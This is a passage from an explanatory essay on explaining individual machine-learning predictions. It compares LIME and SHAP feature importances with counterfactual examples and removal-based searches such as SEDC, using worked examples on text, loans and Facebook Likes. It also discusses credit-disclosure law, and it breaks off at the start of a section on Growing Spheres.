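# Counterfactual examples from local perturbations as a complement to feature-importance explanations

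## Feature importance, perturbed examples and counterfactuals

Feature importance and counterfactual examples are two ways of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A feature-importance explanation scores each part of the input by its contribution to the prediction, and people usually read the scores as a ranking. For a loan application, the ranking might be income, then years of employment, then age. A counterfactual example is an altered copy of the input that gets a different prediction. For a rejected application, it could be the same application with a higher income, which the model approves. Both can come from the same procedure, which alters the input in many small ways, runs the model on each altered copy, and records how the output changes.

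Such explanations are *local*, meaning that they concern one prediction and the input behind it, the *instance*, which may be a sentence, a document or a row of a table. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for text, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) distinguish them from global explanations, which try to describe a whole model. The methods also treat the model as a *black box*, which one can run on any input without looking inside. Sometimes the model's internals are secret, but often they are available and don't help explain its predictions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, for example, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three columns of data, and even that network had 941 weights.

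*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of a local explanation revealing a problem that a classifier's accuracy did not. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. But the words behind one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

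### LIME

The method that turned up those words is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Its premise is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly close to one instance, so that a simple *surrogate model*, usually a linear one, can stand in for it there. LIME builds the surrogate in four steps:

1. Make a few thousand altered copies of the instance. Each copy is a *perturbed example*, and together they form the *neighbourhood* of the instance.
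2. Run the original model on every perturbed example and record the output, normally the probability of the class in question.
3. Give each perturbed example a weight that shrinks with its distance from the instance.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs under those weights. Its coefficients are the feature importances, and the user sees the largest few.

LIME alters text by deleting words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe the default procedure in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For a document with $d$ distinct words, LIME draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, then picks $s$ of the words at random and deletes all their occurrences. It repeats this 5,000 times. The surrogate receives only a row of ones and zeros marking which words remain. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces each deleted word with an "unknown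 word" token. Such a stand-in for an absent feature is called a *baseline value*.

The weight of a perturbed text depends only on the share of distinct words that has gone, $t = s/d$:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall off; the default is 0.25. With this default, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. Since every value of $s$ is equally likely, the average copy has lost about half its words, and much of the neighbourhood is therefore not very local.

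Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, which can affect even the sign of a coefficient. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth near 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Their main results are more favorable to LIME. They prove that for simple decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that determine the prediction. For a linear model, they prove that LIME's coefficient for each word is roughly the model's own coefficient multiplied by a standard measure of how prominent the word is in the document.

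Table rows need a different scheme, because most models cannot accept a row with a column missing. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method, which divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For every perturbed row, LIME picks one bin per column at random, then draws a value within it from a truncated normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training data in that bin. The surrogate's input for a column is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. The user therefore learns how important a range is, such as an income between 20,000 and 32,000, but not how a further 1,000 would change the prediction.

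Here too, the weights fall slowly with distance from the instance. A row with $k$ of its $d$ columns outside the instance's bins has weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, and Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as $\nu = \sqrt{0.75d}$. With this bandwidth, a row that shares no bin with the instance ($k = d$) has weight 0.51, about half that of a row that shares them all.

LIME also fills each column independently of the others, so height and weight, which go together in real people, vary independently in the perturbed rows. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) plots this for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and the LIME-style rows are visibly separated from the real ones. Sampling this way can make the explanation wrong. In *MeLIME* (2020), Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues trained a network to predict the length of a spiral from the coordinates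 of a point on it, then applied LIME at the point (0, 8), where the horizontal coordinate should matter most. LIME gave high importance to the vertical coordinate because it had sampled points off the spiral, where the network's output is meaningless. When they sampled from an estimate of the data's distribution instead, the importance shifted to the horizontal coordinate.

### SHAP

LIME's weighting formula is a convention, and another could replace it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead derives feature importances from stated requirements, using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value, introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the features as players and divides the model's output among them.

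Start with every feature absent and let the features join one at a time. Each arrival moves the output by some amount, the feature's marginal contribution. That amount usually depends on which features joined earlier, so one works it out for every possible order of joining and takes the average. For a feature $i$ in the full set $F$ this comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

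where $f(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's output when no features are present. Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive importance values with this property and two others: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's importance never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

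The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. In their definition, $f(S)$ is the model's average output given the known values of the features in $S$. This average is hard to compute, so practical versions assume that the features are independent, or simplify further by substituting a fixed baseline value such as the column mean for each absent feature. For text, the baseline is often a mask token, and Madsen and colleagues warn that SHAP then depends on the masked sentence still being valid input, which it is for only some language models.

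Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets using weighted linear regression. This is the same computation as LIME with different weights. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the instance, whereas in Kernel SHAP the copies with nearly all features present and those with nearly all absent get equally high weights.

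### Counterfactual examples and what makes a good one

An applicant who has been refused a loan may care less about each feature's contribution to the decision than about what would have got the loan approved. Wachter and colleagues proposed telling the applicant this directly. In their illustration, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan at £45,000. The application with the higher income is a *counterfactual example*, a perturbed example for which the model's prediction differs from the original one. The change of prediction is a *flip*, and the *decision boundary* is the border in the space of inputs where flips happen.

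To find such an example for an instance $x$, they look for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is the prediction loss, which is large when the output $f(x')$ is far from the desired output $y'$. The second is the distance between $x'$ and the original instance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss relative to this distance. They solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the output is close enough to $y'$. They start from several random points and keep the best solution, though the others can serve as alternative counterfactuals. Their optimiser follows the model's gradients, so it does need some access to the model's internals. A search through perturbed examples has the same two aims but only needs to query the model.

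For the distance they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the values in column $k$ from that column's median. A given change thus costs less in a column that varies a lot anyway. Adding up absolute differences, where one might have squared them, tends to concentrate the change in a few columns.

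Their law-school network shows how much a counterfactual depends on the choice of distance measure. The network predicted a below-average first year for a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual that raised the prediction to average had a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4, and an exam score of 20.6. After the researchers adjusted for the spread of each column, the values became 2.9 and 34.1. The search had also put fractions and negative numbers into the column for race, which can hold only 0 or 1, until the researchers forced it to one value or the other.

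Writers mostly judge counterfactuals by four qualities. *Validity* is whether the altered input changes the model's prediction, which a single query to the model can check. *Proximity* is how little the input changed in total, and *sparsity* is how few of its features changed, so a small change to every feature gives good proximity but poor sparsity. *Plausibility* is whether the altered input could occur in reality, which for text includes being fluent. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) also lists diversity as an aim, since several different counterfactuals give more information than one.

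Plausibility does not follow from the other three. Researchers have long been able to change the label a network gives an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. These adversarial examples are valid and very close to the original, but Wachter and colleagues suspect that they lie just outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues insist that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a near one. Madsen and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the correct label, which stays the same in an adversarial example and changes in a counterfactual. The definition used here is wider and requires only that the model's prediction change.

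A counterfactual doesn't fully explain a prediction. In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) describe a hypothetical Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got his loan if he earned $35,000. He still doesn't know why the bank's model put his risk of default at 0.75, or whether, for instance, years of employment count only for people with salaries below $34,000. To find out, he needs something like LIME's equation.

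But the equation is a poor tool for working out which changes would flip a prediction. White and d'Avila Garcez recorded the surrogate's outputs in a LIME tutorial on classifying iris flowers, and in about a fifth of the explanations these were more than 0.4 away from the probabilities they were supposed to approximate. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point using a curve with a single input. When the goal was to bring the score down to −10, one straight-line approximation led to an input where the true score was 91.5, and another led to a local peak. They acknowledge that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted the local slope.

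### One neighbourhood, two uses

From the same set of perturbed examples, one can average the model's outputs to get feature weights, or search for counterfactuals, which are examples where the predicted class changes. A small invented example shows how much the results can differ. A sentiment model scores the phrase "not a bad film", and any score above 0.5 counts as positive. Only the words "not" and "bad" can be removed.

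| Version | Deleted | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a bad film | nothing | 0.8 | positive |
| a bad film | "not" | 0.1 | negative |
| not a film | "bad" | 0.3 | negative |
| a film | both | 0.6 | positive |

A linear surrogate fitted to all four versions with equal weight gives "not" a coefficient of 0.2, because the two versions with "not" average 0.55 and the two without it average 0.35. "Bad" gets a coefficient of 0, because the versions with and without it both average 0.45.

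The Shapley values are consistent with this. Adding "not" first moves the score from 0.6 to 0.3, a contribution of −0.3. Adding it second moves the score from 0.1 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.7, so its average contribution is 0.2. "Bad" contributes −0.5 when added first and 0.5 when added second, which averages to 0.

Yet deleting "bad" flips the prediction. The word lowers the score when it stands alone and raises it after "not", so an average over both situations hides these opposite effects even when the arithmetic is correct. A reader who saw only the ranking would conclude that "bad" was irrelevant, but the third row of the table shows that it matters.

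LIME's closeness weighting would change the fitted numbers. With two removable words and the default bandwidth, the formula above gives the four versions weights of 1, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.0003. The last version then has almost no effect on the fit, and the coefficients become 0.70 for "not" and 0.50 for "bad". If "a" and "film" were also removable, each deletion would be a smaller share of the text, and a fit to the same four versions would give 0.29 and 0.09. The zero therefore depends on a setting in LIME but remains for the Shapley values, which have no bandwidth to adjust.

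The counterfactual "not a film" is also hardly natural English, so its score of 0.3 may reflect only how the model handles odd strings. "A bad film" is the better example to show people. The importances have the same problem, because both averages include that 0.3, but it is harder to see there.

A feature's high importance does not mean that changing it will change the outcome, as Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*. They measure how far top-ranked features are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. Other researchers have used small constructed cases to prove that feature-importance weights can misdescribe a decision.

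Botari and colleagues used a single neighbourhood of perturbed examples to produce both feature importances and counterfactuals for a real classifier. Their program, MeLIME, replaces words with similar ones where LIME would delete them, and it keeps the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring sentences generated while computing the importances. They tried it on the film review "the movie's thesis – elegant technology for the masses – is surprisingly refreshing". The classifier gave this a 0.710 probability of being positive, and "refreshing" came out as an important word. Replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered the probability to 0.470, and replacing "elegant" with "ill-conceived" lowered it to 0.466. Each change flipped the classification to negative. A sentence about technology "for wonderful masses" was among the high scorers, at 0.820, and Botari and colleagues took that score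 as a reason to trust the classifier less.

They also call the high-scoring sentences counterfactuals, although the prediction for those sentences never changed, and some authors use the word for every perturbed example. From here on, "counterfactual" means only a perturbed example that changes the prediction.

A neighbourhood sampled for LIME covers the possible deletions too unevenly to be a reliable place to look for counterfactuals. For a text with 30 distinct words and the default 5,000 samples, the sampling rule above deletes any particular word alone five or six times on average. It deletes any particular pair alone only 0.4 times on average, so about two thirds of all pairs never occur. When no single deletion flips the prediction, a search for the smallest set of deletions that does has to choose which words to remove rather than rely on random sampling.

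## Removing evidence until a decision changes

An early method for choosing which words to remove came from online advertising. Advertisers do not want their ads on pages with adult content, so firms use classifiers to block pages that look objectionable. To explain to an advertiser or publisher why a page was blocked, Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, proposed giving a set of words without which the classifier would have let the page through. Later work extended the method to features of any kind, and researchers have applied the same search to prompts for language models.

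### Deleting words from a web page

Martens and Provost define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes a document's class, so removing only some of them leaves the class unchanged. For one page that their model classified as adult, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense here because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

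Testing every combination of words soon becomes impossible. A page with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million sets of five. Their algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), therefore follows the model's score:

1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. Any word that flips the class by itself is an explanation.
2. Of the sets that have not flipped the class, pick the one whose removal has moved the score furthest towards a flip.
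3. Add each remaining word to that set in turn, run the classifier on every enlarged set, and record those that flip the class.
4. Go back to step 2, ignoring any set that contains an explanation already found. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, 30 by default.

For the 100-word page, this takes about 3,000 queries to the model. LIME makes 5,000 by default, but SEDC uses its queries to test the most promising combinations.

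With a linear model, the first explanation SEDC finds is always one of the shortest possible. Each word adds a fixed amount to a linear score, so SEDC removes the words in order of the amount they add, largest first. Suppose the score crosses the threshold after $k$ removals. Removing the top $k-1$ words was not enough, and any other $k-1$ words add at most as much, so no shorter explanation exists. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear models. Martens and Provost also tried swapping words in and out of finished explanations to shorten them. This made the explanation a word shorter in fewer than 1% of cases and took up to two hours per explanation.

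They tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Half of the pages had adult content. Their linear classifier classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. With at most 30 words per explanation, SEDC could explain 84% of the classifier's adult classifications. The shortest explanation for a page averaged 15.1 words, and finding the first explanation took about three seconds. With a nonlinear classifier, SEDC could explain 82%, and the shortest explanations averaged 11.1 words, but the search took almost three minutes, mainly because the classifier was slow.

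A list of the model's most heavily weighted words would have been a poor substitute for explanations of individual pages. It would need more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages, and "xxx" does not appear among the first 10,000. The pages differ too much from one another; the explanations for 100 of them used 810 different words.

SEDC worked better on the classifier's mistakes, which are the cases people are most likely to ask about. It found an explanation for 90.3% of the pages wrongly labelled as adult, using 9.2 words on average, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for correctly labelled adult pages. Removing "searches" and "airline" was enough to change the label of one harmless page, so a developer could see what the model had learned wrongly. The label of another apparent mistake changed only after SEDC removed 35 words, many of them explicit, and Martens and Provost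 concluded that the human label was probably wrong.

The same example shows why SEDC sometimes returns no explanation. A page with overwhelming evidence of adult content may need more deletions than the limit allows, so SEDC can have the most trouble explaining pages that are clearly adult.

The method also works mostly for explaining why a page was classified as adult. "Non-adult" is the default class, which a page gets when there is no evidence against it, and an explanation of that default could amount to a list of everything harmless on the page. The method can still help when the classifier misses an adult page. On one such page, removing "watch" and "bikini" changed the class to adult.

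Deleting 15 words from a page leaves text that nobody would write. That matters less here than it did for "not a film", because these classifiers use only word frequencies.

### Causal and irreducible sets

For a word, absence is simply a count of zero. An income of zero, on the other hand, is strong evidence about an applicant. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, therefore extend the method by giving each feature a baseline value that suits the application, such as the average income of all applicants. For an instance $I$ that receives decision $c$ from a system $C$, let $I'(E)$ be the copy in which every feature in the set $E$ has its baseline value. Then $E$ is an explanation if

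$$C(I'(E)) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad C(I'(E')) = c \ \text{ for every proper subset } E' \subset E$$

The first condition makes the set *causal*, since changing those features changes the decision. The second makes it *irreducible*, since changing only some of them does not. $I'(E)$ is a counterfactual example, and $E$ is the set of features changed to produce it. "Causal" here refers only to the system's decision. An explanation can show that a low income caused the system to refuse a loan, but not whether low incomes cause people to default.

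"Not a bad film", the invented example from the previous section, has two explanations, {"not"} and {"bad"}, because deleting either word makes the prediction negative. The pair {"not", "bad"} is not an explanation, because "a film" scores 0.6, which is still positive. An irreducible set need not be the shortest one. A decision can have one explanation with a single feature and another with three, as long as removing only some of those three would not change the decision.

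### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

A credit model outputs a probability of default, which the lender's system turns into a decision, perhaps by comparing it with a fixed threshold or weighing it against the interest rate. LIME and SHAP normally explain the probability. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use small constructed examples to show that a feature can matter a great deal to the probability without affecting the decision.

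In Example 1, an instance has three features, all equal to 1, and the baseline value of each is 0. The system computes

$$\hat{Y}_1 = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

and decides "yes" if the score is at least 1. The instance scores 22. The table gives the amount that each feature adds to the score for every order in which the features can join.

| Joining order | $A_3$ adds | $A_1$ adds | $A_2$ adds |
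|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2, A_1, A_3$ | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_2$ | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| $A_2, A_3, A_1$ | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| $A_3, A_1, A_2$ | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| $A_3, A_2, A_1$ | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 6 | 6 |

$A_3$ has the largest weight, but it cannot affect the decision. It raises the score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those alone is enough to bring the score to 1. When both are absent, the score is 0 whatever the value of $A_3$. The only explanation of the decision is $\{A_1, A_2\}$.

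One remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision itself, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". $A_3$ then correctly gets a weight of 0, and the other two features get 0.5 each. But these weights don't show whether a "yes" requires both features or either one is enough. Either was enough in Example 1, whereas Example 2 requires both because its score is $\hat{Y}_2 = A_1A_2$. The next table shows what $A_1$ and $A_2$ add to each decision. $A_3$ adds nothing in any order.

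| Joining order | Example 1: $A_1$ | Example 1: $A_2$ | Example 2: $A_1$ | Example 2: $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A_1, A_3, A_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A_2, A_1, A_3$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $A_2, A_3, A_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $A_3, A_1, A_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A_3, A_2, A_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The feature that joins first gets the credit in Example 1, where either feature is enough, while the one that joins last gets it in Example 2, where the decision needs both. Each feature joins first in half of the orders, so its average credit is the same in both examples. However, reversing the decision requires changing both features in Example 1 and only one in Example 2. The sets of features show this difference, because Example 1 has the single explanation $\{A_1, A_2\}$ and Example 2 has two, $\{A_1\}$ and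 $\{A_2\}$.

In Example 3 the weights are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but changing $A_3$ alone reverses the decision. The positive and negative contributions of $A_3$ cancel out in the average, as they did for "bad" in "not a bad film".

Weights are enough in one common case, when the score is a sum with a separate term for each feature. Setting some features to their baseline values then lowers the score by exactly the sum of their Shapley values, so anyone who knows those values and the distance to the threshold can find every explanation by addition. But a ranking rarely comes with the threshold, and addition no longer works once features interact. In Example 1, subtracting the weights of $A_1$ and $A_2$, which are 6 each, from the score of 22 gives 10, but removing both features lowers the score to 0.

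### Searching with costs, or with a ranking

To find these sets, Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a version of SEDC that they call the evidence-based explainer. It also removes the feature that lowers the score most at each step. In Example 1, removing $A_1$ or $A_2$ alone leaves a score of 11, while removing $A_3$ leaves 2, so the search starts with $A_3$, the one feature that has no effect on the decision. It then removes $A_1$, which brings the score to 1, and $A_2$, which brings it to 0 and flips the decision. Before recording the set, the program tests all its subsets, finds that removing $\{A_1, A_2\}$ is enough to flip the decision, and drops $A_3$. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so this check is slow for long explanations. Martens and Provost had a similar check in SEDC and never saw it remove a word.

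The shortest explanation may not be the most useful. Suppose a system warns a man that he has a high risk of a heart attack. It may be true that the system would not have warned a woman with the same data, but he can do nothing with that information. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore let the user assign a cost $c(I,E)$ to changing each set of features. The search then tries first the sets with the largest fall in score per unit of cost:

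$$\frac{f(I) - f(I'(E))}{c(I,E)}$$

If changing sex carried an infinite penalty, the search would select changes with lower penalties, such as changes to several daily habits. The penalty can represent anything that makes an explanation less useful to the person receiving it, not just money or effort.

A feature-importance method can also set the order of removal. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) presents two algorithms that work this way, LIME-C and SHAP-C. They rank features using LIME and SHAP respectively, then remove the most important ones first until the predicted class changes. In the paper's running example, a model predicts a user's gender from the movies the user has watched. The prediction for a user called Sam stops being "male" once "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible" are removed from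 his list.

Ramon and colleagues compared LIME-C and SHAP-C with SEDC on 13 datasets. SEDC was usually faster, but it took far longer for some instances, while the run times of LIME-C and SHAP-C stayed low and stable. Both LIME-C and SHAP-C found reasonable explanations, though not always the best ones. SHAP-C seemed to perform poorly when one class was much rarer than the other, and SEDC failed to find explanations for some nonlinear models. Ramon and colleagues considered LIME-C a good alternative overall.

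SEDC could fail on a nonlinear model. If either of two words is enough to keep the score high, removing only one doesn't lower it, so the search gives that pair no priority over any other. LIME's random deletions often remove both words at once, so both can rank high. LIME-C also avoids much of the risk of relying on importances, because it checks the result against the model. An inaccurate weight may add unnecessary words to the explanation, but removing the words LIME-C returns still changes the predicted class.

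### Loans

Fernández-Loría and colleagues then compared their method with SHAP using real data on 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. All the loans had a 13% interest rate and a three-year term. A logistic regression predicted default from twelve features, and a simulated lender refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%.

SHAP gave the same most important features for two of the lender's refused applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4, with the loan amount first. Their counterfactual explanations were different. For Loan 1, a request for $28,000, lowering the loan amount to the average was enough to get approval, but raising the income to the average worked only if something else changed too, such as the length of the credit history. For Loan 4, either change was enough by itself. Loan 1 had six explanations and Loan 4 had fifteen, and the loan amount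 was the only one they shared.

The situation in Example 2 also occurred in these data. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues restricted SHAP to the loan amount and income of Loan 4, each feature got a weight of 0.5. They then considered a stricter lender, with a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower. This lender would approve the loan only if both features changed, but the weights would still be 0.5 each.

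All these results use the average of each column as the baseline value. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried *model-based imputation*, which predicts the baseline value for each feature from the applicant's other features. They fitted the predictions, one linear regression per feature, on applicants whom the system would approve. The explanations changed completely:

| | Loan 1 | Loan 4 |
|---|---|---|
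| Loan amount compared with the average | $16,122 higher | $12,372 higher |
| Loan amount compared with the prediction | $123 higher | $1 higher |
| Income compared with the average | $9,065 lower | $15,065 lower |
| Income compared with the prediction | $32,568 lower | $32,926 lower |
| Explanations with averages as baseline | 6 | 15 |
| Explanations with predictions as baseline | 1 (income) | 1 (income) |

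When averages replace the removed values, a sufficient reason for refusing Loan 1 is that the applicant asked for too much, but when predictions replace them, the only reason is that the applicant earned too little. Fernández-Loría and colleagues interpret this change as showing that similar applicants ask for similar amounts.

Much of it is probably an artefact of the features. Every loan has the same interest rate and term, so the monthly installment determines the loan amount, and the installment was one of the features used to predict that amount. The regression would therefore return almost exactly the requested amount, whatever similar applicants had asked for. The two ends of the applicant's credit-score range also predicted each other so well that the difference was zero for all four loans examined.

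Replacing the loan amount with its average creates a different problem, because it pairs an average-sized loan with the monthly installment for $28,000, which is impossible at this rate and term.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline to suit the audience. An investor may want to know how a loan differs from the average, while a 20-year-old student with a short credit history would learn more from a comparison with other students. The choice of baseline also affects SHAP's weights.

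### Facebook Likes and donations

A person may have liked hundreds of Facebook pages, which makes Shapley values hard to calculate. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used data on 587,745 US users and 10,822 pages, with one feature per page. A logistic regression predicted whether a user was over 50, and a fictitious firm advertised to the 1% of users with the highest predicted probability, those above 41.1%. One of these users, who had liked 64 pages and had a predicted probability of 42%, was actually 34.

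They ran SHAP on this decision five times, with 4,100 samples per run. Paul McCartney's page was the only one in the top three every time. Elvis Presley's appeared there three times, and William Shakespeare's and "The Hobbit" once each. The top three became consistent only with eight times as many samples, which increased the time per run from 3 to 21 seconds. The counterfactual search takes a tenth of a second and gives the same result every time. It found that removing any one of five Likes, including those for McCartney and Presley, would have stopped the ad. So many single Likes were decisive because 42% is barely above the cut-off.

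Among 500 targeted users, SHAP's top three pages varied more between runs for those with more Likes. For users with the most Likes, usually only one page was in the top three in all five runs. The search took about 15 seconds in total to find one explanation for each user. The five SHAP runs took about an hour, so each was almost 50 times slower than the search.

The comparison puts SHAP at a disadvantage. A logistic regression's score, before it is converted to a probability, is a sum with one term for each Like, so one can calculate the Shapley values for that score directly, without sampling. The instability comes from applying SHAP to the yes-or-no decision, and it would also affect models with interactions between features.

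The researchers also tested their cost function on these data. The shortest explanations often contained obscure pages, so the researchers set the function to penalise removing unpopular pages more heavily. One user's original explanation consisted of a celebrity gossip page with 1,353 Likes and a memorial page with 2,248. The new explanation had four pages, but they were pages most people would recognise, such as "Pink Floyd" and "American Idol".

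When a system combines several models, it is not obvious which prediction to explain. Using data from a veterans' organization, Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a household would donate and another to predict how much. The system multiplied the two predictions and sent mail to the 5% of households with the highest expected donation. For one of these households, the average size of past gifts (the feature AVGGIFT) had a negative SHAP value in the model for the amount, which seemed to count against sending mail. Yet the feature was part of all six counterfactual explanations for why the household got mail. Another feature, which marks male veterans, had one of the highest SHAP values but appeared in none of these explanations.

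The negative value can result from the same averaging that gave "bad" a weight of zero, if one large negative contribution outweighs several small positive ones. Part of the mismatch, however, arises because the SHAP values described the two predictions separately, while the counterfactuals described the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP could also be applied to the decision, but argue that the weights would still not show which changes would reverse it.

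### Many explanations, and features that are not actions

Having fifteen explanations for one refused loan is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single answer, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that one can rank the explanations by cost and show only the first. Wachter and colleagues see the variety as an advantage, and think that several diverse counterfactuals will often be more informative than the closest one. Shapley values are unique once the baseline is fixed, but the averaging that makes them unique also makes Examples 1 and 2 look identical.

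The harder problem is who chooses which explanations to disclose. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that partial disclosure gives a lender considerable power over the applicant, which it may use in its own interest. A cost function makes the lender's preferences explicit only to those who can see it. If the lender disclosed many explanations to be fair, it would eventually reveal the model.

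Barocas and colleagues also object that changing a feature is not the same as taking an action. Suppose an applicant could get credit either with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the same job. If earning the raise would take six months of grueling work, the applicant might as well wait. Moving to a better-paid job would raise the income sooner but reset the length of employment, so the lender might refuse again. If the applicant stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, so a smaller raise than the explanation suggests could be enough.

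The search misses all this because it changes the chosen features and holds the others fixed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a mortgage applicant who changes jobs to earn more, then fails to qualify because the new job is too recent. They suggest letting applicants rank features by how hard they are to change, and adding rules against impossible combinations. Neither would account for the way a new job changes both income and time in the job. Wachter and colleagues come closer by proposing to calculate changes in income together with changes in career, but someone then has to model how the two are related.

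Removing evidence is also a poor way to set a target for an applicant. For Loan 1, the method shows that the lender would have approved a loan of average size, but it does not show the largest amount the lender would have approved. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that the applicant may want to know that amount. The method is better suited to explaining why the lender refused.

### Credit law in the United States and the EU

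US lenders have to give applicants the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. It may select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. This amounts to ranking features against a baseline, and the lender does not have to check whether changing them would have reversed the refusal. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with such notices for decisions made by complex algorithms, but the circular was separate from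 the rule and its official interpretation.

Barocas and colleagues see a good reason for the American approach. People have an interest in knowing what counted most against them, even if a counterfactual would be more useful for their next application. A counterfactual that includes only the easiest change could leave out the most damaging factor.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice considered what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), after a phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found insufficient as an explanation. The Court of Justice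 held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It added that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual would fit that description, although the judgment does not oblige companies to provide one.

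## Searching a neighbourhood for the nearest flip: LORE and Growing Spheres

To find how far a feature has to move before a decision changes, a method must try many values, not just a baseline. Growing Spheres does this by sampling outwards from the instance until the prediction flips. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) generates rows on both sides of the decision boundary and fits a small decision tree that gives rules for changing the prediction.

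### Growing Spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed Growing Spheres for people who can run a model but have no other data and don't know how it works. A doctor using diagnostic software may be in this position. For an instance $x$, the aim is to find the counterfactual $e$ with the lowest cost

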